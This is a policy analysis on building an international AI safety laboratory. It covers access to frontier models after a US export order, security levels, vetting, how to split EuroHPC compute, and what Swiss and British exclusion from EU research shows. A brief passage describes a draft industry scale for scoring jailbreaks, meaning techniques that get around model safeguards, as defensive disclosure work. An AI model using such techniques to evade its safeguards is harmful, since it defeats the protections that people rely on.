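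Holding the weights would give more protection, because a company cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computers. But the laboratory would first need American permission to take the weights abroad. The June order also required a licence to pass the models on to others, so the American government could still claim a say over which members used them. Firm terms for structured access would probably be easier to get than permission to export a new model's weights.

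The laboratory might also challenge an order in court. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that the American export rules did not fit the June case well. The government treated access to the models as an export, but users had only potential access to answers that did not yet exist, and the Commerce Department had previously said that such potential access was not a release. A new control category might have extended the rules to model weights, but the Trump administration had withdrawn the rule that would have created it. These are good arguments, but a lawsuit that took a year would do little to help an experiment that stopped in June.

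The University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A laboratory also needs contracts, because a government's promise would not oblige an unwilling company to supply anything. The American government could license named laboratory staff in advance and agree to give, say, 60 days' notice before withdrawing access. It could withdraw access sooner in an emergency, but researchers should at least be able to keep their results and finish tests relevant to the emergency.

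A government could still break its promise, so the laboratory should always have other models to study. Models with published weights would stay available. RUSI finds that some of them are now close to frontier systems on tests of hacking ability, although the best closed models are still stronger at the most difficult attacks. A laboratory that had built its tests to run on several models could have continued much of its work in June.

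The EU's AI Act might also give the laboratory's researchers a legal route to models sold in Europe. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office require access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and the Office could appoint the laboratory's researchers. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American framework, which sets its threshold for government access in secret. However, companies are already reluctant to open their models to a regulator and might become less frank with the laboratory. A company might also leave the European market if an American order forbade what European law required.

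### Security levels and release stages

Petropoulos and colleagues divide the research of their proposed laboratory into two security levels. Programmes at the lower level would usually run through networks of universities and companies across Europe. Programmes at the upper level would produce knowledge that people could use for harm as well as good, such as advances in AI cybersecurity. These programmes would nearly always use in-house teams at a secure central site, with very little outside collaboration. The laboratory's leaders would assign each programme to a level after a three-month trial, during which the programme's director would refine the plan with independent experts.

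This arrangement lets many countries host research without spreading the most dangerous material among them. But it sorts whole programmes, and one safety programme can contain both harmless and dangerous work. A team in Lisbon could write software for running thousands of tests without seeing the questions or the answers. The laboratory would include more members if it classified individual tasks and files wherever it could separate them.

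The plan also has three stages for releasing the laboratory's own models:

1. The laboratory publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can build on it.
2. When models become too dangerous to publish, it licenses the weights to qualified companies, which help to fund its research in return.
3. When models pose extreme security risks, it keeps the weights and runs the models for customers itself.

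A mistake at the first stage is permanent. The laboratory might publish a model that seems safe and find a year later that a new technique makes it much more capable. Licensing is difficult for a different reason: a paying company could hold weights that a partial member's scientists are not allowed to see. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the laboratory refuse companies with worrying links to untrusted governments, much as Article 22(5) does, but member governments might still resent being trusted less than a paying customer.

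A safety laboratory that borrowed its models would have few of its own to release, but it could apply the same stages to its tests. It could publish ordinary benchmarks and license more sensitive tests to national AI safety institutes, but it should keep the most dangerous tests to itself and run them on request. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs an answer key, and that key would be useful to anyone trying to make such a weapon.

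### Clearing countries, institutions and people

Nationality is a poor guide to individual behaviour, and a strict rule based on it can exclude the people a project needs most. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them may have helped to build. Nationality is still the quickest basis for deciding who can see sensitive work, because a passport is easy to check in person. It is also relevant because some governments can pressure their citizens abroad by threatening relatives at home.

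Clearing institutions for access allows inspectors to check their buildings, computer systems and ownership. An institution can also sign a contract and pay for a breach, which an individual scientist usually cannot. Article 22(5) mainly clears institutions, based on where they are located and who controls them. But a trustworthy university may employ a careless researcher, and inspectors who approved its laboratory last year will not know who has joined since.

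Individual clearance vets each person who will use the model, which is fairer than a nationality rule. But it is slow, and it depends on records that the person's home government may hold. One government may also not trust another's checks. A small country with no vetting service for AI researchers could be unable to send anyone, however good its scientists are.

The number of people with access matters at least as much as how the laboratory selects them. Suppose that each cleared person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 2% with 20 people and about 18% with 200. These figures are invented, but the risk rises with each person added, so most researchers should use structured access even if all of them have passed the same checks.

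Vetting also does not stop outside hackers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British institute, said in October that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. A company would be right to ask whether the laboratory's security at least matched its own, but it could not fairly demand perfect security, since the company had not achieved that either.

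The best arrangement would probably be to clear the institution's premises and systems first, then the individuals who need a particular model. Nationality should be one consideration in the individual check, not an automatic bar. The laboratory should still record it. Anthropic had to cut off everyone partly because it did not know which of its users were foreign. With good records, American staff could keep working under a similar order. The members should decide beforehand whether they want that, since non-American members would be helping to pay for research that only Americans could do.

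### Barring a member from work it pays for

The founders should allow the laboratory to bar a member's staff from a project the member helps fund. Without this power, each new member would increase the risk to every project, and companies would lend only their less sensitive models. But a bar should apply to a named project and expire after a year unless the other members renew it. Otherwise a precaution taken during one dispute could easily become permanent.

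A member denied access should still receive the safety benefits of the research. Chatham House argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes does not make the United States readier for a global emergency caused by AI, and weakens the evidence and trust needed to respond to one. The same applies to a laboratory's members. If one member's hospitals or banks fail because nobody warned it, the damage may well spread to the others.

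Suppose researchers find that a new model can break into a patient-records system. The project's members need the full details to repeat the test. A member barred from the project needs to know which software is vulnerable, how serious the danger is and how to fix it. The laboratory can share this information without revealing the instructions that made the model carry out the attack.

A shared scale would help the laboratory send such warnings quickly. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting one for jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The laboratory could send every member the scores for a new technique while keeping the technique secret. It could also require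 a warning within 24 hours when the scores are high.

Even a careful warning can show an attacker where to look, so the laboratory may need to tell the software's maker first and wait for a repair. It should then warn all its members at the same time. If the project's members could protect their hospitals weeks before a barred country heard of the problem, that country would be in more danger because of research it had helped to fund.

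The barred member may also doubt a summary it cannot check. It could nominate an expert whom the other members trust, perhaps from a third country, to read the full report and confirm that the summary is accurate. This would not satisfy every government. If the laboratory suspected the member's own intelligence service of planning to misuse the findings, it might have to withhold even the summary, but it should still warn that country of any direct threat to its people.

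## Who should get access to the computers?

Unlike a published result, an AI chip can serve only one team at a time, and its idle hours can't be saved for later. A shared laboratory therefore has to choose between its members' projects every day, even when the members get on well.

Unlike copied weights, computer time is also easy to withdraw, because the operator can end a member's access to the laboratory's computers at any time. This makes compute safer to share, but it gives the host country power over everyone else, because its government can order the site to lock out foreign users or cut off the electricity.

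### How EuroHPC divides its machines

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, splits each machine's time according to who paid for it. Under the 2021 EuroHPC Regulation, the EU can pay up to half the cost of the most powerful supercomputers and up to 35% of the cost of mid-range ones. The host country or countries pay the rest. EuroHPC owns the most powerful machines and shares ownership of the mid-range ones with the host countries. It chooses an organisation to run each machine on site.

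The EU gets a share of the computing time equal to its share of the cost, and the countries that paid the rest get the remaining time. Suppose the EU pays half the cost of a machine that provides 10 million hours a year, and five countries pay the other half. Researchers from across Europe can compete for 5 million hours, and the five countries agree how to split the other 5 million.

Companies doing EU-funded research and public bodies can use the EU's share for free, and access is normally awarded through peer review. EuroHPC can sell up to 20% of the EU's share at market prices. Its director must give direct access when the EU requests it for an emergency or for the EU's own security and defence. Under the 2021 text, use of the machines should focus on civilian applications, but *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) removed those words. Researchers from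 a partner country could therefore have to wait while a machine is used for defence work.

Only EU member states can host EuroHPC machines, and a country that already hosts one normally has to wait five years before bidding for the next generation. Spreading the machines across countries persuades many governments to pay. Axner (2026), in slides on EuroHPC's AI programme, gives a budget of EUR 567.8 million for the most powerful class of machine, half of it from the EU. For mid-range machines and upgrades, the EU contributes 35% of EUR 153.1 million. These are the largest shares the EU can pay, and national governments cover at least half of the bill in both cases.

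### What British and Swiss researchers can use

Researchers outside the EU can use the EU's share of computing time if their country is associated to the right programme. This can be a Framework Programme, the Digital Europe Programme (which funds computing and digital skills) or, for the planned gigafactories, the Connecting Europe Facility (which funds transport, energy and digital networks).

| Machines | Association needed (any one is enough) | United Kingdom | Switzerland |
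|---|---|---|---|
| Bought by the original EuroHPC body, set up in 2018 | Horizon 2020 | No automatic right | Yes |
| Bought after 2020 | Horizon Europe or Digital Europe | Yes | Yes |
| Planned gigafactories | Horizon Europe, Digital Europe or Connecting Europe | Yes, subject to security conditions | Yes, subject to security conditions |

The gap in the British column comes from a literal reading of the Regulation. The United Kingdom took part in Horizon 2020 as a member state and then under its withdrawal agreement, so, unlike Switzerland, it was never associated to that programme. The gap looks more like an accident of timing than a policy. EuroHPC's Governing Board can admit users from any country in justified cases, so British researchers may still get time on the older machines.

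British researchers have the right to use the newer machines because the United Kingdom is associated to Horizon Europe, not because it joined EuroHPC in 2024. Joining EuroHPC gave the government a place on the Governing Board. It also allows a host country, with the Commission's agreement, to invite the United Kingdom to help pay for a machine in return for part of the host's share of the computing time. British researchers would then have some hours that they did not have to compete for with researchers from across Europe.

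A country can have a place on the Board without having a vote on every decision. When the Board sets the conditions for using the EU's share of a gigafactory, the EU holds half the votes and its member states hold the other half. The United Kingdom therefore has no vote on these conditions, although its researchers will have to follow them.

The Governing Board can also grant computing time to international organisations. An AI safety laboratory with that status could apply to use EuroHPC machines before it bought its own. It should not rely on them for urgent work, though, since the Board could refuse or the EU could need the machine.

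### AI factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC's AI factories combine supercomputers designed for AI with help for the researchers and companies that use them. The Council expects even the most advanced of them to develop mainly mid-sized models. The factories are built around EuroHPC supercomputers, so the association rules for machines bought after 2020 should apply to them too.

A gigafactory would have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory. In July 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to EUR 10 billion in EU and national funding, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) put the whole plan at EUR 30 billion but found that only about EUR 1 billion had been committed. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according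 to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

The public share of computing time will be much smaller at a gigafactory than at a EuroHPC supercomputer. The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, participating countries must at least match its payment, and a mostly private consortium covers the rest. Public access is proportional to these payments. If the EU and the host country each pay 17% of the equipment cost at a site that provides 100 million hours a year, each gets 17 million hours and the consortium keeps 66 million. British and Swiss researchers would compete with everyone in the EU for the EU's 17 million.

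The host country manages its own share of computing time. According to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, public funders will receive their time over five years, and member states that pledged money but were not chosen as hosts can buy time at the selected sites. This arrangement is useful for an AI laboratory because a country that loses the competition to host still has a reason to contribute.

Countries outside the EU cannot host a gigafactory, and the public funders must approve any access deal with a foreign organisation that might raise security concerns. The EU can also bar companies from the consortium if their country has not joined EuroHPC, although it will normally admit them if their government has signed a cooperation agreement. British companies can take part because the United Kingdom is a EuroHPC member. Each site's hosting agreement must apply the same conditions to users from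 outside the EU, so a British team should meet them, but a team from a country outside EuroHPC could be turned away even if its country is associated.

These rules are more open than Swiss researchers had reason to expect. In early 2025 a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the gigafactory plan was normally aimed at EU countries and that the comparison with CERN was only symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). The comparison is a little odd, since CERN's founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality and a gigafactory cannot be built there.

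Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme both end in 2027, and the gigafactories are due to open in 2028, so British and Swiss researchers will probably need their governments to join the next programmes before they can use the new machines. An AI laboratory should avoid tying access to an agreement that expires before the computers are ready.

### The European Future AI Initiative's machine time

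The Élysée says EFAI will rely partly on public computing capacity. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). AI agents write the site's articles and no human reviews them before publication, so the figure is best treated as provisional.

If that estimate is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. Axner counted about 30,000 GPUs on EuroHPC's machines in January 2026, with another 27,000 coming soon. EFAI would use about a fifth of that combined total if all its computing time came from EuroHPC. It would also have about ten times as much computing time as OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build language models, which received just over 10 million GPU-hours (OpenEuroLLM, 2025).

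It is unclear how EFAI will divide computing time between research teams, or whose machines will supply it. The founding countries could give hours from the shares they control. They could also ask for some of the EU's share. EuroHPC can set special access rules for projects it considers strategic, and the 2026 amendment allows free time for projects that develop open frontier models and win an EU-wide competition.

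If the 100 million hours came from the EU's share of time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, British and Swiss researchers, who depend on that share, would have much less to compete for. The EU's share is at most half of the total time, so 100 million hours would take about 40% of it or more. If the founders gave their own hours instead, most of the lost time would be lost by researchers in the seven countries that chose to create EFAI.

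A total in GPU-hours also doesn't account for how good the chips are. EuroHPC's fleet includes several generations, and an hour on an old chip does much less work than an hour on a new one. Any laboratory that promises its members hours should convert them into a standard unit. Otherwise, a member could receive all its promised hours on machines that other members don't want.

### Dividing 100 million GPU-hours

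Suppose an AI safety laboratory had 100 million GPU-hours a year. It could award 70 million by scientific merit, divide 20 million among members according to what they paid, and reserve 10 million for urgent tests and for researchers from countries that do not pay.

A member that paid 5% of the budget would be guaranteed 5% of the 20 million hours, or 1 million. That would run about 114 chips all year, enough for a small national team to do useful work. Its researchers would have to win any further hours in the merit competition. If payments alone decided the allocation, the same country would get 5 million hours.

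| Share of merit-based time its researchers win | Total under the mixed rule | Total if all time follows payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 5 million |
| 5% | 4.5 million | 5 million |
| 8% | 6.6 million | 5 million |

The country gets more time under the mixed rule only if its researchers win more than about 5.7% of the merit-based time. The figure is above 5% because every member gives up some time for the reserve. A member that paid 40% would be guaranteed 8 million hours instead of 40 million, and would have to win about 46% of the merit-based time to make up the difference. The largest payers will therefore probably ask for a bigger guaranteed share.

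If they can, the founders should avoid allocating all computer time according to what members pay. Under that system, a weak project from a rich country runs before an excellent one from a small country. The laboratory would also have no time in reserve, so it would have to ask a member to give up hours whenever it needed to test a dangerous model quickly.

Allocating time by merit favours experienced teams, which write better proposals and usually have friends among the reviewers. The guaranteed hours can help newer teams get the early results that a strong proposal needs. The laboratory should still check how members use these hours, because a government could otherwise use them to train a commercial or military model. EuroHPC requires the organisations that run its machines to submit an audit report and usage data every year, and a safety laboratory could publish a similar account.

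The reserve of 10 million chip-hours would cover eleven emergency tests that each used 5,000 chips for a week, or 840,000 chip-hours. But 5,000 chips would be almost half of the laboratory's machines, and they would already be in use when the emergency began. The laboratory would need the right to pause other work, and should give the interrupted teams their hours back later. It should also decide in advance who can declare an emergency. EuroHPC leaves that decision to the EU, which would be hard to copy in a laboratory where no member is in charge.

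Urgent tests could also use up the time meant for researchers from poorer countries. The laboratory could reserve, say, 4 million of the 10 million hours for those researchers, and release unused emergency hours every month.

### One central site or several?

One large site is usually cheaper to run than several small ones. It is also better for training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. The EU allows a gigafactory to spread across several countries, but a single consortium must run it, very fast networks must connect the sites, and at least one site must be big enough to count as a gigafactory by itself. The EU evidently does not expect several small sites to replace a large one.

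Safety research depends less on a single site, because researchers can split a test with 100,000 questions between five machines and combine the answers. Even model developers can use machines at different sites. OpenEuroLLM's computing hours came from four EuroHPC supercomputers, in Finland, Italy, Germany and Spain.

Countries can also share a single machine housed in one place. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EuroHPC and six countries are jointly funding LUMI-AI, which will be in Finland. At least five of those governments have accepted that the building and most of the local jobs will be in another country.

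A central site is more secure if its host is trustworthy, because confidential weights stay in one place. But a laboratory with several sites need not keep confidential weights at every site. It could use members' machines for models whose weights are already public, which would leave more room at the secure site for work that has to happen there.

A central site is much worse if the host leaves or locks the others out. Suppose each host country has a 2% chance of doing so each year. With one site, the laboratory has a 2% chance of losing all its compute. With five equal sites in different countries, it has almost a 10% chance of losing at least one, but each loss would take only a fifth of its machines. Spreading the machines out therefore makes losses more frequent but much less likely to close the laboratory, while the average loss stays the same.

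Having five sites would not protect the laboratory if the United States restricted the sale of new chips or spare parts, because every site would suffer at about the same time. Stan notes that the gigafactories will still use American chips, and LUMI-AI will too, although its cooling and the connections between its processors are European.

Owning the computers gives a laboratory only limited protection against a host government that blocks access to them. EuroHPC owns its most powerful machines, and the Court of Justice of the EU can settle disputes over its hosting agreements. That helps because every host is an EU member state and has to obey the court. A laboratory with hosts in, for example, Canada and Japan would have no such court unless its founders agreed on one. Even then, a government that had already blocked access might ignore the ruling.

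The best arrangement for a safety laboratory is probably a main site with about three-quarters of the compute and a smaller secure site in another country with the rest. If the main host left, the laboratory would keep 25 million of its 100 million computing hours, enough for the whole reserve and 15 million hours of other research. To test models, the second site would need its own staff, copies of the laboratory's tests, and permission from companies to hold their models there. The laboratory should also run everything from the second site for a few days each year to check that the backup works.

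## What happened when Switzerland and the United Kingdom were shut out?

Switzerland lost full access to the EU's research programmes twice, in 2014 and in 2021, and the United Kingdom spent the first three years of Horizon Europe outside the programme. Each time, the EU was in a dispute with the country's government over something other than research. National funding kept many scientists in European projects but could not make up for the leading roles and prestigious grants they lost.

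### The Swiss immigration vote of 2014

In February 2014 Swiss voters narrowly backed quotas on immigration from the EU. The quotas conflicted with an agreement that lets Swiss and EU citizens live and work in each other's countries. Switzerland then declined to sign the Croatia Protocol, which would have extended this right to citizens of the newest EU member. Horizon 2020 had just begun, and Switzerland needed a new agreement to take part in it as an associated country. The EU refused to conclude one.

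Switzerland had no defined status for eight months, according to *The consequences of compromising the EU's free movement of persons principle*. During that time its scientists missed two deadlines for European Research Council (ERC) grants. Times Higher Education's *Swiss count cost of defying EU border rules* reported that the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, promised to fund strong ERC applications itself.

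Under a compromise that took effect in September 2014, Swiss researchers could again win EU money from the part of Horizon 2020 that covered ERC grants and researchers' moves between countries. They could also join most projects in the other two-thirds of the programme, but the Swiss government had to pay their costs. The dispute ended when Swiss politicians agreed in December 2016 on a weaker immigration law without outright quotas, according to Science|Business' *Switzerland's exile from EU research is a cautionary tale for the UK* (2017). Full association followed in 2017.

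### The failed treaty of 2021

Switzerland needed a new agreement when Horizon Europe began in 2021. It had been negotiating a wider treaty with the EU that would have set common rules for Swiss access to the single market. The Swiss government rejected that treaty on 26 May, and on 14 July it announced that the EU would treat Switzerland as a non-associated country, according to Swissinfo's *Why is Horizon Europe important for Switzerland and the European Union?*.

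The new terms were harsher than the compromise of 2014. Swiss researchers could no longer win grants from the ERC, the European Innovation Council or the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for researchers to train and move between countries (Swissinfo's *EU confirms Swiss 'third country' status for research projects*). They could join about two-thirds of Horizon Europe's calls at Swiss expense, but they could not coordinate a project because a new Horizon Europe rule barred coordinators from non-associated countries.

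The dispute also affected ITER, the fusion reactor in France. Swiss companies have in effect been unable to help build it since the end of 2020, according to *Swiss Participation in the European Union's research and innovation programmes and initiatives* (2023), from the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI). Switzerland had joined ITER through the EU's membership, so it had no seat of its own. Its work at CERN continued because it belongs to CERN under a separate convention that does not expire with an EU budget.

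Switzerland stayed outside for four years. It signed a new agreement with the EU in Bern on 10 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *Switzerland joins Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and Euratom programmes*). The agreement applied retroactively from 1 January 2025.

### The British dispute over Northern Ireland

The December 2020 trade agreement between the United Kingdom and the EU provided for British association to Horizon Europe. *Brexit and Horizon Europe* (Cavallaro, 2021), written days later, treated full access as probable, although the two sides still had to agree the terms.

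The UK and the EU then disagreed over Northern Ireland. As part of leaving the EU, the British government had accepted the Northern Ireland Protocol, which kept EU rules for goods in Northern Ireland and required checks on many goods arriving from Great Britain. The government delayed some of these checks, and in 2022 it proposed a law that would override parts of the Protocol. The EU would not complete the association during this dispute.

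In August 2022 the British government requested formal consultations under the trade agreement, arguing that the EU was breaking its commitment, but these did not produce association. In February 2023 the two sides agreed the Windsor Framework, which eased the checks. They still had to settle what the United Kingdom would pay after missing the start of the programme, and they announced a deal only in September. Association began on 1 January 2024.

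Throughout this period, British researchers could apply for EU grants as if the United Kingdom were about to become an associated country. The EU could not pay them until it did, so the British government guaranteed funding for successful applicants. Scientists who won ERC grants had to choose between moving to a member state or an associated country to keep the EU grant, as some did, and staying in the United Kingdom with British funding instead.

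### How a country can lose access without breaking a rule

Switzerland's and the United Kingdom's rights ended with the old programme, and the EU declined to grant new ones. It did not expel either country, and neither government had misused grants or broken the programme's rules.

In 1999 Switzerland signed seven agreements with the EU, on subjects including research and the movement of people. SERI notes that only the research agreement needs regular renewal. It came into force in 2002, just as the programme it covered was ending, so Switzerland had to negotiate again and did not become associated until 2004.

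The timing makes research a convenient means of pressure, because the EU can withhold a new agreement just by waiting, whereas it would normally need grounds and a procedure to suspend one already in force. The result is much the same for a scientist in Zurich, but withholding leaves the excluded government in a weaker position, with no accusation to answer and no date when the exclusion will end. Written suspension clauses offer no protection either, since there is no agreement to suspend. The United Kingdom could point to a promise in a treaty, but that did not get it in.

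The founders of an AI safety laboratory could easily recreate this problem. If countries joined for five years at a time, every renewal would give each member a chance to demand something unrelated, such as a lower tariff. Under CERN's convention, membership continues until a country withdraws or breaks its obligations. An AI safety laboratory could do the same and put end dates only on optional projects.

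### What national money could replace

The Swiss government budgeted CHF 2,651 million to make up for the exclusion of 2021–2024, according to SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025). It set aside CHF 1,822 million to pay Swiss partners in the calls they could still join and CHF 829 million for national alternatives to the grants they could no longer win.

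The direct payments seem to have worked well. The table uses figures from SERI's 2023 report and SERI's *The Impact of Switzerland's Participation in the EU Framework Programmes* (2026).

| Period | Swiss status | Project participations a year | Funding a year (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Associated | 626 | 358 |
| 2014–2020 | Partly associated, then fully associated | 710 | 435 |
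| 2021–2024 | Not associated | 610 | 431 |

From 2021 to 2024, Swiss researchers took part in 14% fewer projects a year than under Horizon 2020, even though about a third of the calls were closed to them. The comparison is rough because the later figures are incomplete, and it doesn't show that the mix of grants changed. Under Horizon 2020, 1,141 of the 4,967 Swiss participations were grants to a single institution, such as ERC grants. The rest averaged about 547 a year, fewer than Switzerland's yearly total while it was outside Horizon Europe. Switzerland therefore appears to have taken part in almost as many joint projects as before.

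They lost more in the roles they could play in joint projects. Swiss institutions coordinated 277 such projects under Horizon 2020, or about 40 a year. At that rate, they would have led roughly 160 projects during the four years when they had no right to coordinate. A coordinator usually shapes the proposal and chooses many of the partners, so a country that can only join projects led by others has less influence over the research topics.

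The national alternatives to ERC grants were generous but less prestigious. *Beyond the Horizon*, a commentary on the Swiss exclusion, points out that the alternatives lacked international recognition, which put excellent researchers at a disadvantage later in their careers. Roland Siegwart, a professor at ETH Zurich, had made the same complaint about the 2014 replacements, telling Science|Business that they were "not so shiny on your CV". A government can match the value of an ERC grant, but it cannot reproduce the international competition that makes the grant prestigious.

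Under Horizon Europe's rules, a Swiss university was an "associated partner" even though Switzerland was not an "associated country". *Beyond the Horizon* notes that this was hard to explain to foreign colleagues preparing a proposal. Some may have decided that working with a Dutch partner would be simpler.

Replacement money can also arrive slowly. Swissinfo reported that Swiss federal spending on research was CHF 413 million (16%) lower in 2021 than in 2019, mainly because Switzerland had stopped paying into the EU programme. The government funded its researchers project by project, so part of the drop probably came from the time it takes to choose and start projects.

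Money would be even less useful to a country shut out of an AI laboratory. Its government could pay its scientists' salaries and perhaps buy them computers, but it could not buy them access to an unreleased model if the company that owned it had agreed to share it only with the laboratory.

### Measuring the harm

Many of the most striking figures come from simple before-and-after comparisons. In the programme that ended in 2013, Switzerland had 3.9% of all project coordinators and ranked seventh. In the first 18 months of Horizon 2020, it had 0.3% and ranked 24th, according to Science|Business. EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, estimated that it had missed out on up to eight ERC grants for young and mid-career scientists. These losses were real, but the first months of a programme are not typical of the whole, and by the end of Horizon 2020 Switzerland ranked eighth among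 all countries for funding and 16th for coordination.

Cavallaro and Lepori used a better method in *Institutional barriers to participation in EU framework programs*, comparing Swiss and British universities with European universities of similar size, reputation and experience in EU projects, before and after each political shock. Suppose British universities won 20% fewer projects after the Brexit vote while the comparison group won 5% fewer. Cavallaro and Lepori would attribute the difference of 15 percentage points to the vote and the other five to a wider trend.

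Research by Cavallaro found that uncertainty after the 2016 Brexit vote harmed British participation more than limits on funding harmed Swiss participation in 2014–2016, even though British researchers still had full access to Horizon 2020 at the time. Cavallaro argues that the Swiss did better because their government promised to fund every participant and because most people expected the dispute to end without a wider break with the EU.

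British researchers lost out largely because foreign partners and their own universities were cautious. Research partners want to work together again after a project ends, so they avoid anyone who may soon have to leave. Cavallaro (2021) reports in *From Horizon 2020 to Horizon Europe* that some British universities discouraged their staff from coordinating projects. The universities most central to European networks suffered most, and participation by small British companies fell steeply. British universities' success in winning ERC grants did not measurably decline, because scientists can apply for most of these grants without foreign partners.

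Cavallaro and Lepori's results cannot separate the effect of feared exclusion from the other effects of Brexit. British universities also did worse in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, probably in part because young researchers were unsure whether they could settle in the United Kingdom. That uncertainty would have been a problem even if everyone had known the country would be associated. An Oxford–Berlin study that Cavallaro cites found a 30% rise in British citizens emigrating to EU countries after the vote. But it covered citizens of every occupation and ended before the exclusion began, so it is poor evidence of how many scientists left because of exclusion from Horizon Europe.

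Much of the damage that people blame on the British exclusion had already happened by 2021. In an opinion article for Science|Business, campaigners estimated that without Brexit the United Kingdom would have taken part in 2,742 more projects in 2017–2020, about 30% more than it did. The campaigners had an interest in a large number, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Brexit, but Cavallaro and Lepori's findings point in the same direction. Attributing the whole difference between British grants in 2015 and 2022 to exclusion would therefore exaggerate its effect.

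The pandemic makes the later period harder to judge. Research Professional News (2022) counted the institutions involved in applications to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions. Between 2020 and 2021, the number fell by 25% in EU member states, 26% in the United Kingdom and 59% in Switzerland. The pandemic and the change of programme affected all three, but if Swiss involvement had fallen only as much as the EU's, it would have been nearly twice as high in 2021.

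The United Kingdom was also outside the programme in 2021, yet its applications held up as well as the EU's. The British could still apply and expected association to follow, while the Swiss had just learned that they were excluded. This evidence covers only one year and one type of grant, but it suggests that a credible prospect of joining can keep people applying for a while.

That confidence does not last. In 2022 EPFL's academics received 130 invitations to join Horizon Europe projects, 20% fewer than in an average year of Horizon 2020, and invitations to Marie Skłodowska-Curie networks fell by 64% (Science|Business). These figures have no comparison group, and EPFL was campaigning for association when it published them. Still, they show the same caution among partners that Cavallaro and Lepori found. Philipp Treutlein, a quantum physicist at the University of Basel, told SERI that his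 group became less involved in international work after an extended period of exclusion, and that such trends "can take hold quickly".

### Did scientists stop working together?

Scientists can write papers together without an EU grant, so publications are another way to measure the effect of exclusion. Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024*, studied co-authorship between nine EU countries and their main partners in six fields, including computer science, medicine and physics. She found no substantial change in collaboration with the United Kingdom after Brexit.

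Hladchenko measured the share of papers with foreign co-authors and the intensity of collaboration. Intensity is how often two countries publish together divided by how often they would do so by chance. If British scientists appear on 8% of German papers but only 4% of all papers, the intensity is 2. The measure prevents a country from looking like a close partner only because it publishes a lot.

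Her result is reassuring, but it does not test the effect of exclusion. Her statistical model fits a steady trend from 2010 to 2024, so it could hide a dip of two or three years. Papers also appear long after the grants that pay for them, and many British teams were still working on Horizon 2020 projects in 2022.

*Gender Differences in International Research Collaboration in European Union* (2025) gives a gloomier account. It shows a shift in England's international papers after 2019 and attributes this to lower participation in EU projects, but it does not test that explanation against others, such as the pandemic. The exclusion started in 2021, so the projects it prevented would have produced few papers by 2022, when the data end.

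Together, the studies suggest that exclusion harms formal projects much more than friendships between scientists. Scientists who already know each other can still find ways to write papers together, but they cannot so easily run a clinical trial in ten countries. An AI safety test that needs a shared secure site would be at least as difficult to arrange.

### Recovery after return

British scientists recovered fastest where they could apply alone. In 2024, their first year back, they won 56 ERC Advanced Grants (about EUR 140 million), more than any other country in that round. British applicants have had a 17.3% success rate in Horizon Europe, compared with an EU average of 15.7%, according to Renda and colleagues.

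Joint projects have taken longer to recover. Renda and colleagues describe British participation in these projects as still recovering. They cite a Science|Business article in which the Russell Group, which represents leading British research universities, put it at 60–70% of past performance. Britain's late start also reduced its total funding. By the end of 2025, British organisations had received about EUR 300 million less from Horizon Europe than Norwegian ones, although the British economy is seven times as large.

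Of the proposals submitted in 2025 that the EU had evaluated by September, 43% involved British institutions. Proposals come before grants, so British participation will probably keep rising. But a partnership that formed in 2022 without a British member may have no reason to add one now.

It is too early to measure the Swiss recovery properly. SERI considers the first results positive, and Swiss universities are coordinating projects again, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland successfully returns to Horizon Europe science programme*. SERI plans a fuller account of Swiss participation for the first half of 2027.

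Some Swiss researchers now fear that high Swiss salaries will make a joint proposal look expensive and lower its score, according to Euresearch's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). Euresearch, whose job is to help the Swiss take part, calls these fears unfounded and says that the Commission has never treated high salaries as a weakness. The exclusion may partly explain the concern. While the Swiss government paid, a Swiss partner cost the rest of the team nothing, but now it takes a share of the same grant.

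After the first exclusion, Andreas Mortensen of EPFL expected the damage to last at least five years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

### Should research depend on other disputes?

According to the FDFA, the Swiss foreign ministry, the EU judges Swiss association in light of its overall relations with Switzerland. There is a reasonable case for this. The EU offers association as a benefit to countries it has good relations with, and has no duty to offer it to everyone. If a government could ignore the agreements it found burdensome and keep the ones it liked, other partners and some member states would want the same treatment.

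The EU's case for exclusion was strongest in 2014, because the Swiss vote threatened free movement, and a programme that pays researchers to move between countries depends on it. The British dispute had a weaker connection to research, since it was about checks on goods, but the EU could still say that a government proposing to override one treaty was an unreliable partner for another. The case was weakest in 2021, because Switzerland had broken no treaty and had only declined to sign a new one.

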